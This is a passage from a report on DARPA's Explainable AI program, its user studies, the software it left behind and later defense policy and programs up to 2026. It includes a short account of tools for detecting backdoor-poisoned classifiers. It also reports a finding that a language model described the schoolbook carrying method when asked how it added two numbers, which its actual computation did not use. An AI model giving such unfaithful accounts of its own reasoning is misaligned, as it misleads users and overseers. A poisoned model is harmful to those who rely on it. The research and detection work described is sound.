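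These rules answer two of DARPA's original questions, "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?", more directly than heat maps do. But in an experiment with about 200 Mechanical Turk workers, the rules raised the share of correct predictions only from 61.4% to 63.9%. The experiment may have hidden part of the benefit, because all participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, and those without the rules could have worked some of them out for themselves. The fourth rule also gives little help with the questions it covers.

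Other parts of the project used explanations to improve the system rather than to inform its users. In one, people marked the important image regions in 6% of the training data, and the researchers trained the network to rely on the same regions. They then tested it on questions whose usual answers differed from those in training, so that a network could not do well by guessing the answers most common in training. It answered 46.7% of them correctly, compared with 41.2% for existing methods built on the same basic network. In another, the system wrote reasons for several competing answers and checked which reasons fit the image best. This added 4.5 percentage points to the accuracy of an older model but only 1.2 to that of a newer, stronger one.

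These experiments led Ferguson and colleagues to describe three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, an explanation shows how the system works. At the next, it gives users the information they need to make better choices. At the highest, the user and the system work together through the explanation, which the user can edit to change what the system does. For example, a person might tell an aircraft detector to ignore the tail markings and look at the wing tips, and the detector would do so. An earlier version of *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* gave another reason for the change, that many teams in the program were getting better results when users interacted with explanations.

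The team's evidence for the highest level is thin. In one test, workers tried to improve an aircraft detector built from a single example by choosing which of five features it should count against a match. They picked a helpful feature 38% of the time, against 20% for random choice. But their wrong choices did so much damage that the detector's average F1 score changed by only 0.006. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed objects and false alarms. A version in which people painted the distinguishing parts of the aircraft themselves was still in progress.

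People did better at choosing among the plans of an agent that had to follow written directions through a realistic model of a building. The agent showed them its five best-ranked routes, and they picked the one that seemed to fit the directions best. Their choices raised the score for following directions from 60.2% to 69.0%, while always picking the best of the five would have scored 84.6%. The gain is useful, and the method resembles PARC's proposal that operators inspect flight plans before launch. However, the participants saw only where the agent would go, not why, and they chose a plan without editing anything.

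Ferguson and his coauthors called this work formative, but they also wrote that the usefulness of explanation "rises considerably" when people can interact with it, which is a stronger claim than their published numbers yet support.

### Brittle agents and stubborn users

In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) drew four lessons from the Charles River Analytics project. Explanations have to be closely tailored to their setting. Causal models allow rich explanations, but it is not always clear how to present them. Many reinforcement-learning agents that seem to perform well are extremely brittle and cannot be usefully explained. People form "fantastically wrong" mental models of AI systems, which are often hard to correct.

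The lesson about brittle agents exposes a problem with the program's plan, which mostly assumed a capable system whose reasons only needed to be explained. Suppose an agent avoids enemies in the usual version of a game but walks into them when a wall moves slightly. "It turned back because an enemy was near" may be true of one move, but a user would reasonably conclude from it that the agent understands enemies in general. An accurate explanation may be that the agent has memorized a narrow set of situations, which is a good reason not to deploy it. David Jensen, who co-wrote the paper, had already helped show that popular interpretations of Atari agents failed when researchers rearranged the game.

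The psychology team had expected good explanations to improve a user's mental model. But if people hold on to a wrong model, a good explanation may come too late, or they may interpret it to fit what they already believe.

### Lessons from tutoring systems

Clancey and Hoffman thought many of these difficulties were old. In their contribution to the collection, *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that the field had overlooked decades of work on intelligent tutoring systems, which teach a subject by setting problems, following the student's reasoning and responding to mistakes. Clancey had worked on such systems since his attempts to teach medicine with MYCIN's rules. In a talk during the program, Clancey (2019) called the recommendation software of companies like Netflix primitive compared with the expert systems of the 1970s. He added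 that MYCIN's developers had used its explanations every day to improve its medical models.

The psychologists described the older findings in more detail in a later paper (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, 2023). Research from the 1970s and 1980s had shown that people misinterpret explanations and need a dialogue to clear up the confusion. It also showed that users often pursue their own goals instead of following advice, that one mistake can lead to another until the situation is beyond repair, and that help can annoy people.

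A tutoring system handles such problems with a model of teaching, which depends on a model of how people learn. If a student keeps making the same mistake in algebra, the tutor might offer a simpler problem that isolates it. Similarly, if an intelligence analyst overruled three correct alarms from night videos, an explainable system could show what it can detect in the dark. Most of the program's systems had no model of the individual user. Rutgers came closest by simulating a learner, but the learner was a general one, and the method did not track what a particular person had understood.

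The criticism is fair, though the designer of an algebra tutor knows the correct steps and can compare them with the student's. Nobody has a similar answer key for a deep network, so software can't easily check whether a user's account of the network's reasoning is right. Research on tutoring can therefore help developers decide when and how to explain, but it can't help them find the true explanation.

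### What counts as good evidence

After the program, the psychologists turned to what developers should have to prove. Hoffman, Miller and Clancey took the subject to an audience of psychologists in *Psychology and AI at a Crossroads* (2022), which asked how complex systems might explain themselves. The 2023 paper was more practical. Hoffman and colleagues set out twelve principles, and three of them amount to a standard for experiments:

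- The task should be real work, or close to it, and hard enough that people need the AI.
- The participants should be the people who will use the system, including experts in the subject.
- Researchers should find out how participants reasoned, for instance by asking afterward "Why do you think the AI system did that?"

They warned against convenient substitutes such as classifying birds. By this standard, much of the program's evidence is preliminary because it came from Mechanical Turk workers looking at everyday photographs. Rutgers' X-ray study would do much better, even with only eight participants, because nearly all of them were radiology residents doing a medical task and they explained their decisions in writing.

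Another principle is that people may ignore explanations. The paper cites a study of nutrition decisions in which Gajos and Mamykina (2022) gave some participants an AI's explanation without its recommendation. These participants made better decisions and learned more than people who saw the recommendation, with or without an explanation. Apparently they had to think about the explanation because they had no answer to copy. Almost all the program's interfaces for decision-making presented an answer along with its explanation, so this result suggests designing and testing interfaces that give only the explanation.

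The psychologists also criticized the chain of steps from explanation to trust that had guided the program's early research. They said it reflected a computer science perspective, although their own team had published it in 2018.

Strict standards can make testing too slow and expensive to be useful. The psychology team's *Requirements for the Empirical Assessment of Human-AI Work Systems* (2021) listed 15 requirements for experiments but also proposed dropping some of the constraints of laboratory research. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues developed this argument in *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in Empirically Evaluating Human–AI Work Systems* (2023), where a "work system" means the people and machines that do a job together. They argued that a developer testing a prototype cannot be expected to run a long series of large, complex experiments, and gave guidance on avoiding "unnecessary rigor"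 in design, statistics and online studies. Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller (CLS) Co-authored Paper Published in Wiley Online Library* (2023) summarizes the standard as whether the work system is learnable and useful.

This test is sensible for deciding whether to continue with a prototype, but less suitable for judging explanations, because a work system can be learnable and useful even if its explanations contribute nothing. To show that the explanations help, a team still has to compare the system with and without them, as the Naval Research Laboratory's template required.

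### Which claims the experiments support

The managers and the researchers agreed that explanations have to fit their setting, that measurement was immature and that computer scientists needed help from people who study users. The managers had called the program a catalyst, and the psychologists likewise called it a major impetus for the field. Because the program had employed or funded all of them, their agreement about its difficulties is more convincing than their agreement about its importance.

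The program's managers and researchers disagreed most about what an explanation is. The managers wanted a portfolio of techniques and ways to measure how effective each explanation was. The psychologists and the Raytheon BBN team came to see explanation as something people do with a system over time, which makes it harder to score any one display. The managers had moved partway toward this view by 2021, when they predicted that systems able to take advice as well as give explanations would be key to closer collaboration.

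The experiments clearly support the claim that explanations have to fit the task. Saliency maps helped Rutgers' participants predict a classifier's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its correct answers, and similar maps did not help people predict how a system would answer questions about images. The evidence for interaction is mixed. The strongest evidence comes from Oregon State's After-Action Review, which roughly doubled the number of problems people reported in an agent's reasoning. But that procedure changed how people studied the explanations and did not let them edit anything.

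The Dallas experiment with cooking videos also supports Charles River's warning about mental models, because first impressions affected how much people relied on the system. The higher trust in Charles River's own pedestrian detector is therefore less reassuring, since people can trust a system more while badly misunderstanding how it works.

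## Software and research that outlived the program, 2021 to 2026

In its 2016 call, DARPA promised that the program would end with a library of software modules for building explainable systems. The 2021 result, the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), was closer to an archive. It combines a searchable repository of separate contributions with one integrated software framework.

Kitware, a software company that had worked on the Berkeley team, put the toolkit together to gather the program's results in one public place and find companies and agencies that would use them. Turek had led a computer vision group at Kitware before he joined DARPA.

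The repository's contents are very mixed. XAITK lists code for the Dallas team's tractable models, several data sets, demonstrations, and the psychology team's scales and checklists. It also includes a "Stakeholder Playbook" on what lawyers, procurement officers and trainers need from explanations, and a paper on running experiments remotely during the pandemic. These materials are useful to preserve, but they are not modules of one library, so a developer who wanted to combine Rutgers' teaching examples with Oregon State's reward bars would have to write the connecting software.

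### A library for saliency maps

Kitware built a library for one kind of explanation, saliency maps. The library, described in *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023), first produces many altered copies of an image, as RISE does, and then combines the model's outputs for those copies into a map.

The package has standard input and output formats for each step, so a developer can change one step without rewriting the other. The second step depends on the task. A classifier returns a score for each label, but an object detector also draws boxes, and hiding part of a truck may shift its box as well as lower its score. The package therefore includes D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors. It also includes the method that Greydanus and colleagues used on Atari agents.

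All of these methods work from outside the model, so the package can be used with models built in different software frameworks. Another reason for this choice, according to XAITK, is that testers may not have access to a model's internals. In 2023 the choice also excluded Grad-CAM, which needs a network's internal values. The Department of Defense later funded the package for testing the department's own image models.

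Hu and colleagues suggested that saliency maps could help a buyer choose between two models with similar test scores. For example, one aircraft detector might rely on wings and engines and another on shadows, in which case the second would fail on a cloudy day. They tested the idea by comparing two detectors on VisDrone, a collection of about 10,000 aerial images. Based on the maps, one detector appeared to recognize pedestrians mainly by the head and feet and the other by the torso.

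This difference is real, but the maps don't show which detector is better. Neither detector had an obvious flaw like the reliance on shadows, and Hu and colleagues left open whether any measurable property of the maps predicts how a model will perform on new data. The package later gained a first such measure, entropy, according to XAITK's *v0.13.0* release notes. Entropy is low when a map concentrates on a few pixels and high when it is spread out, but it doesn't measure whether the map marks the right pixels.

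Kitware designed the package for data scientists and other machine-learning practitioners. DARPA's end user would benefit only indirectly, if a developer used the maps to fix or reject a bad model.

The *xaitk-saliency* package still appeared to be maintained in early 2026. Anaconda listed version 0.14.1 around September 2025, and version 0.14.2 was out by February 2026, according to DepScope, an independent index of software packages. But few people seem to use it. DepScope gave it 0 out of 20 for popularity, and version 0.14.1 had fewer than 600 downloads from Anaconda in its first three weeks, some of them probably automated. Total downloads are higher, since the package is also available elsewhere.

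### Finding tampered classifiers

Carnegie Mellon's team also built an interactive tool that helps a person examine a classifier that may have been "poisoned," a problem DARPA had not emphasized in 2016. Someone poisons a classifier by tampering with its training so that it behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in the input, then gives a wrong answer. The XAI program worked with TrojAI, a program that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) set up to detect such models. IARPA funds research for US intelligence agencies.

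Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated detection systems alone. He recommended that automated systems pick out suspicious models and that people make the final decision.

Turek gave no figures, and automated detectors may have improved since then. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of the explanations, because it didn't include anyone who examined the same classifiers without the tool. Still, this is a sensible use for explanation, because an inspector has time to experiment with a model, and a misleading explanation does less damage if the inspector can test it before acting on it.

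### What other researchers took up

RISE has one of the clearest records of later use. Kitware's package includes versions of it, and researchers have adopted RISE's deletion and insertion tests. Hu and colleagues used the tests to check maps that show how two similar-looking pedestrians differ, for instance in their shirts or shoes. The 2025 survey *Explaining What Machines See* is better evidence of independent interest than Kitware's package, because Kitware had been part of the program.

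VQA-X, a data set of human-written reasons for answers to questions about images, became a standard test for models that explain their answers in sentences. Maxime Kayser and colleagues (2021) made it one of three data sets in their benchmark *e-ViL* and asked human judges whether each explanation justified the answer. Like the original work, this tests whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

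Other researchers also adopted the psychology team's satisfaction and trust scales. Prashan Madumal, Tim Miller and colleagues (2020) used both in an experiment with 120 people who watched agents play StarCraft II. Miller had written papers with the psychology team, so his early use of the scales was unsurprising. The scales are easy to use because they take a few minutes and suit almost any system, but they can mislead researchers who use them in place of a test of understanding. In the experiment reported in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people had to choose the best age to start claiming Social Security. They rated empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones, although only the useful ones improved their understanding of the system.

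### How many papers test explanations on people?

The program's managers had called user studies the gold standard for judging explanations. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that most of the field had not adopted this standard.

Researchers working with a professional librarian searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". They left out reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English, which left 18,254 papers. A second search narrowed these to the 253 that also contained phrases like "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people then scored each of the 253 and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the other 237, 128 included a test of the method on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

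The 0.7% depends heavily on the second search and is best read as a minimum. That search looked for words like "human" or "user" followed closely by "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The list does not include "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 120 participants". It would also miss any experiment that the abstract left out.

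Suh and colleagues argued that even if their search was off by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite a survey by Meike Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which evaluated explanations with users. Those papers are not typical of the whole field, but the survey suggests that the true share could be many times higher than 0.7%, though still a minority.

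The more reliable finding is that 109 of the 237 papers, or 46%, used the language of human evaluation without testing their own method on people. Some of these compared the method's output with labels people had supplied earlier. Others claimed that their models were explainable by design and so needed no experiment. Bell and colleagues' work with decision trees gives good reason to doubt that assumption.

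Many of the 128 papers that tested on people did so poorly. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some had only two or three experts, and many used students in place of pilots or doctors. Suh and colleagues also found evaluations that only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or showed them an obviously bad alternative. The Naval Research Laboratory's scoring system was meant to catch faults like these.

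The program may still have affected the field. Suh and colleagues did not report how the share of tested papers changed from year to year, so it could have risen after 2017, though most of the literature remained untested.

### Evidence for and against

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argued that systems that recommend an answer and then explain it give users the wrong task. Better testing would not fix that design problem. He now described even contrastive explanation, which he had helped popularize, as mostly a way to persuade people to accept a machine's recommendation.

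Miller compared such a system to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and defends it, even when unsure. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller proposed building systems like Prudence and called this approach "evaluative AI".

Miller's argument depends on distinguishing two things a user may need to explain. A doctor has to work out what is causing a patient's symptoms and, if an AI system recommends a diagnosis, why the system chose it. Ordinary explanations help with the second problem, but the first is the doctor's actual job. Miller drew on the psychology team's account of abduction and on Klein's research, in which experts think of a few likely possibilities and look for evidence about each. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing their attention on one possibility too early.

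Under Miller's proposal, DARPA's analyst might ask whether a video of a parked truck shows loading, and then whether it could show a repair. The system would list the evidence for and against each possibility and leave the conclusion to the analyst.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this kind using the "weight of evidence". For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, the usual definition is

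$$\text{weight}(h:e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not }h)}$$

The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less likely. In an invented example, the truck's rear door is open in 60% of loading videos and 20% of other videos. The open door's weight for loading is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. The engine is running in 15% of loading videos and 30% of the others, which gives a weight of −0.69. If the two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, the analyst can add their weights, and the total of 0.41 slightly favors loading. The analyst should also consider how common loading is.

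In Le and colleagues' experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this approach than with recommendations or with explanations given without a recommendation. They also relied on the system less. However, under-reliance was slightly higher than with recommendations, meaning that people more often failed to use the system's help when it was right. These results are encouraging, though Miller was testing his own proposal.

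Analysts using this approach still need to know when the system is wrong, because the weights come from a model that may not have recognized an open door correctly. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to images of skin cancer. The evidence there consists of visual concepts, whose names may fit only loosely, like the labels from network dissection.

People may also dislike the extra work. Miller cites 2021 experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that tested methods such as making people decide before they saw a recommendation. These methods slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve participants' results, and participants liked them least.

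Miller thought evaluative AI suited important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider, not every decision. It would suit an analyst deciding whether to report a video as evidence, but not one facing thousands of videos, because choosing which videos the analyst sees first is already a recommendation.

### Looking inside language models

Mechanistic interpretability is a successor to network dissection. Its researchers try to work out which computations inside a network produce its outputs. Both approaches involve looking for meaningful parts of a network and testing them by changing them. David Bau, who developed network dissection with colleagues, also coauthored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

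Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used this approach on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained another network to separate the model's activity into features that are easier to interpret than single units. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active as an intermediate step before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

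They also found a clear case of a plausible but false explanation. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum and working out the last digit separately. When it was asked how it had done this, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The bird classifier's sentences had the same weakness in 2016, but this time researchers could check the explanation against the computation.

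Mechanistic interpretability is mostly for researchers and developers who want to understand, audit or change a model, whereas XAI was aimed at end users deciding when to rely on one. Its results also need a specialist to interpret them. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic reported that analyzing even a short prompt could take a few hours of human work. An intelligence analyst with a queue of flagged videos could not use such a method directly, but a developer might use it to find a fault before the analyst saw the system.

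## Effects on defense policy and later DARPA programs, 2019 to 2026

The program's effect on government is harder to trace than its effect on research, because officials seldom cite the papers behind a policy. Its influence is documented only where a later effort cites the program, uses its software or employs its people. Other similarities between the program and later efforts are weak evidence of influence, because explainable AI was a popular subject by 2019 and officials could have learned about its ideas from many sources.

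### The "traceable" principle

In October 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Department of Defense, proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted reworded versions of all five principles in February 2020.

The "traceable" principle comes closest to the XAI program's purpose. The board had wanted "technical experts" to understand the department's AI. The department broadened this to "relevant personnel", who should "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". The department also asked for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

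The principle mainly requires good records. Suppose DARPA's analyst wants to know why the system flagged a video of an empty parking lot. The developer could satisfy the principle by documenting where the training videos came from, who labeled them and how engineers tested the system, without answering the analyst's question. A system could also give a reason for every alarm and still violate the principle because nobody had kept a record of its training data. Records matter most after an accident, when an investigator needs to know which version of a model was running and what data it had been trained on, information that a heat map can't provide.

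The principle mentions neither explanations nor DARPA's program, so it resembles the program only loosely. "Governable" is even less closely related. It requires that people be able to detect unintended behavior and switch a system off, which is part of what DARPA meant by managing AI effectively, but an operator can switch off a drone without knowing why it misbehaved.

### Turning the principles into procedures

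In June 2022 the Department of Defense published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which outlines how to integrate AI responsibly under the department's ethical principles. One of its six tenets is "warfighter trust", which the department planned to earn through training, testing, real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users. The goal resembles DARPA's "appropriate trust", but these methods rely mostly on evidence of how well a system performs and make little use of explanations for its outputs.

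The Department of Defense revised Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and that trained operators be able to understand the interface. The interface requirement predates the XAI program, since it was already in the 2012 version. The revision tied weapons to the AI principles and called for technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. This last provision resembles the XAI program's goal, but it gives the job of explaining to people rather than to the machine.

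In November 2023, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) released the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of online checklists and tools that covers a project from the first idea to monitoring after deployment. The toolkit made the principles easier to apply but kept their emphasis on documentation. For example, one of its six groups of activities is "log for traceability".

The saliency package from the Explainable AI Toolkit is the documented case of the program's software entering defense testing. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office paid Kitware to develop it further as part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a collection of software for testing the department's image models. The package went to testers rather than end users, and the funding doesn't show how often they use it or whether it has changed a decision to buy or reject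 a model.

### Four principles from NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, dealt with explanation much more directly. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jonathon Phillips and colleagues proposed that:

- a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- the people who receive an explanation should be able to understand it;
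- the explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works;
- the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST usefully separates its second principle, that an explanation be understandable to its audience, from its third, that it accurately reflect how the system reached its output. The sentences that Berkeley's network wrote about birds would satisfy the second but might fail the third. NIST's scheme is better on this point than the checklist from the program's psychologists, which omitted whether an explanation is true.

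The fourth principle overlaps with DARPA's question "When can I trust you?", but it requires the system itself to recognize its limits. This would help an analyst with little time if the system's confidence were reliable. But a classifier can be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training data, and would then give a wrong answer when it should have given none.

NIST's principles are not binding, and the paper did not set a test for any of them. Their overlap with the program's ideas does not show that the program influenced them, since many researchers outside the program were also distinguishing understandable explanations from accurate ones.

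### The strategy of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that changed the priorities of the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025 (Department of War, 2026). According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy and two other memoranda of the same date together set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed.

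Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he kept the term "Responsible AI" but redefined it to mean that models must be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and of usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He gave the CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for model objectivity, and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. None of these requirements addresses whether users understand the models.

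The strategy does not mention or repeal the five principles of 2020. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his directives, so if the principles still apply, they are subordinate to those directives. A Department of Defense instruction on public affairs still uses some of the older vocabulary in calling for "lawful, ethical, responsible, and secure use" of AI, and cites an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025.

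Testing is a harder case because the key sentence is ambiguous. Hegseth wanted to "eliminate blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation. He could have meant removing obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing as one of the obstacles. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute. The principles and the toolkit are department policy, so the board could apparently waive them. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the blockers, which is a fair reading of the tone but goes slightly beyond the text, where responsible AI appears in a separate section.

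Two of Hegseth's other orders could affect explanation more than the section on responsible AI does. One is to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The program's psychologists had warned that a user's knowledge of a system goes out of date when the system changes. Few user studies take less than a month, so the next model would arrive before researchers had found out whether an explanation helped people use the current one.

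The other order is to judge AI projects mainly by how much people use them and by their effect on the mission. Usage is a poor measure of appropriate trust for the same reason that a high trust rating is. Effect on the mission would be a better measure if the department could separate a project's effect from those of other factors. The word "interpretable" appears once in the strategy, where it describes the results of pressuring adversaries.

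The department was already emphasizing speed before 2026. Its previous AI strategy was also a plan to "accelerate the adoption" of AI, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy*. Officials in 2023 presented responsible AI as a way to adopt AI faster, but their successors were more inclined to see its procedures as a delay. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has said that the department historically used too little AI. Annett and Giordano report his view in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, but they see the new policy as a shift in who makes decisions.

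### In the Moment

DARPA's own research turned to decisions that have no right answer. Turek spent the second half of his talk on them when he presented the XAI results to the National Academies in July 2021. A medic with two casualties and time to treat only one may face such a decision, and experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat. In these cases, there is no correct answer against which to check the decision or its explanation.

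Turek proposed comparing a machine's decisions with those of people others already trust. He took the idea from medical imaging. Several radiologists will outline the same brain tumor slightly differently, so a fair test of software compares its outline with the whole range of theirs. For difficult decisions, researchers would give a set of scenarios to a group of reference decision-makers, infer from the responses what each person tends to value, and do the same for the machine. The machine gets a high alignment score if its values lie where the group's are concentrated. Turek's illustration included one score of 0.83 and another of 0.1.

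In an invented example, a medic must choose between treating a badly wounded soldier and a lightly wounded one who could soon return to the fight. Across 20 such scenarios, three trusted medics treat the badly wounded soldier first in 15, 16 and 18 cases. One algorithm does so in 16 cases and another in 5. The first algorithm is better aligned with the medics, although nobody has ruled that any single choice was correct.

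In March 2022, DARPA announced In the Moment, a program built on this idea and focused mainly on battlefield triage. Its manager, Turek, also ran XAI and had presented the two ideas side by side. The documented link between the programs is Turek more than any shared method. Both programs were about when to hand a decision to a machine, but XAI aimed to have the machine give its reasons, whereas In the Moment tests whether the machine decides as a trusted person would.

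The newer approach avoids some of XAI's difficulties, since nobody has to interpret a heat map or build a mental model of the machine. Turek's list of decision-makers to test also included people working alone, whom the XAI program's standard experiment had left out, along with AI systems and people working with AI. However, a machine can match the medics' choices in the test scenarios for reasons the medics would reject. If every badly wounded soldier in the scenarios were on the left of the screen, an algorithm that always chose the left would score well. Explanations might reveal this, which is an argument for using both methods.

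DARPA is still funding similar work. CoVar (2026), a small AI company, announced an award in April 2026 for a DARPA effort called Predictive Psychological Architectures for Decision-Making. CoVar will model "key decision-maker attributes", the In the Moment program's term for the values it measures, but the announcement does not mention that program or XAI. CoVar's chief technology officer hoped to find factors that reduce "friction" and make people more willing to delegate difficult decisions, though willingness alone is a lower standard than appropriate trust.

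### Proofs as explanations

Several later DARPA programs try to get assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave as intended, by combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. One is Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, which began in 2022. AI Forward, the initiative that followed DARPA's AI Next campaign, focused mainly on trustworthiness. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* lists "explanation and assurance" among the techniques in the agency's portfolio of more than 30 AI programs.

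The newest of these efforts, and the one most concerned with explanation, is CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), for which DARPA invited proposals in February 2026. Its rationale resembles XAI's. Machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, which has slowed its adoption in critical military uses, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

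DARPA objects that companies currently add reasoning programs to language models as an afterthought. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that the agency wants to integrate the two tightly, using components such as neural networks, Bayesian models and logic programs. The result should be as flexible as machine learning but rest on proofs with "strong logical explainability and computational tractability".

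In the truck-loading example, a neural network might output the facts about the truck, the person and the box, and a logic program would apply the rule that defines loading. The rule and the facts make up the proof, which an analyst can check line by line. The proof is also faithful, because it shows how the program actually reached its conclusion. "Tractability" means the program can find its proofs in a reasonable time, which usually requires restricting the kinds of rule it may use, much as the Dallas team restricted its probabilistic models.

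The weakness of a proof is that it starts from facts supplied by the network. If the network misclassified a shadow as a box, a valid proof can reach a false conclusion, and it can't show why the network made that classification. A proof also doesn't justify its rules, which was Swartout's complaint about traces. Tight integration might help with the network's errors, for example if the rules could make the network process the input again when its facts conflict.

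CLARA resembles DARPA's 2016 strategy of building interpretable models, but Daigle doesn't mention the XAI program in her report. DARPA's staff almost certainly knew about the earlier program, though.

### AI Forge

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, returned to XAI's original problem, but for much larger models. It said that experts often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output. This makes such models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan recommended a program "led by DARPA" to advance interpretability, control and robustness against attack.

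DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the resulting program, AI Forge, on June 1, 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) names Matthew Marge as the program's manager. University teams will do the research, using computing power and models from the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Eight of those companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies had agreed on the research problems at a workshop in January, the month of Hegseth's strategy. DARPA hopes the research will speed up the adoption of AI, which fits that strategy.

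DARPA's list of problems, *AI Forge*, does not mention the XAI program. For interpretability, it aims to move "beyond explanations in routine settings toward operational interpretability". DARPA uses this term for verifiable methods that work on large systems and suit the user's role. If "routine settings" was meant as a criticism of earlier research, it applies in part to the XAI program, which used everyday photographs and cooking videos.

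| | XAI program (2016 plans) | AI Forge, interpretability (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Users understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI | Personnel understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty, anticipate failures and oversee it |
| Systems | Classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents | Large models and the agents built on them |
| Users | People of average expertise in the task, with no tailoring | Distinct roles, each with suitable explanations |
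| Measures | Satisfaction, mental models, task performance, trust, correction of errors | Benchmarks relevant to the mission, and causal claims that researchers can test |
| Length of a project | Four years | 12 months |

The biggest change was in what DARPA accepted as an explanation. In 2016 it was willing to consider programs that "rationalize" a decision with a plausible story. In 2026 it warned that automatic explanations could be "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead to dangerous over-trust, and asked for continuous checks on them. It also dismissed methods that only report that a feature mattered, and wanted to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they behave under stress. Atrey and colleagues had made roughly the same objection to heat maps of Atari agents, and Charles River's causal models were an early attempt to answer it.

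Another problem is to explain failures that appear only after many steps, without access to the model's internals. Suppose an AI agent that schedules supply flights sends fuel to the wrong base on Friday because it misread a message on Monday. An explanation of Friday's decision alone would be accurate but nearly useless, because the decision was sensible given the earlier misreading. DARPA wants tools that record the whole sequence and trace the failure back to Monday. A related problem extends the test operator's question from 2016, "Why did you do that?", to far more capable systems. The goal is to explain why an agent took a sequence of actions, including how it set goals, made plans, used tools and updated its memory.

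DARPA is vaguer about testing with people. It wants operators to be able to "predict, explain, and audit" a model's behavior, and only an experiment with operators can show whether they can. The interpretability section of the report doesn't mention such experiments. A benchmark could include them, or it could be only an automatic score, which Gunning and Aha had said was no substitute for tests with users. The omission is more worrying because AI Forge projects are short. XAI's teams took more than a year to reach their first formal evaluations, and an AI Forge project would be over by then.

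### Who is taking part

DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about their interest in AI Forge, according to its program page. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which runs the program's website, lists 129 participating institutions, including all seven universities that led XAI teams. This is weak evidence of continuity with XAI, since the list covers much of American academic computer science and doesn't show whether the same researchers are involved. The companies and institutes that led the other XAI teams can't lead AI Forge projects because only US universities and military academies are eligible.

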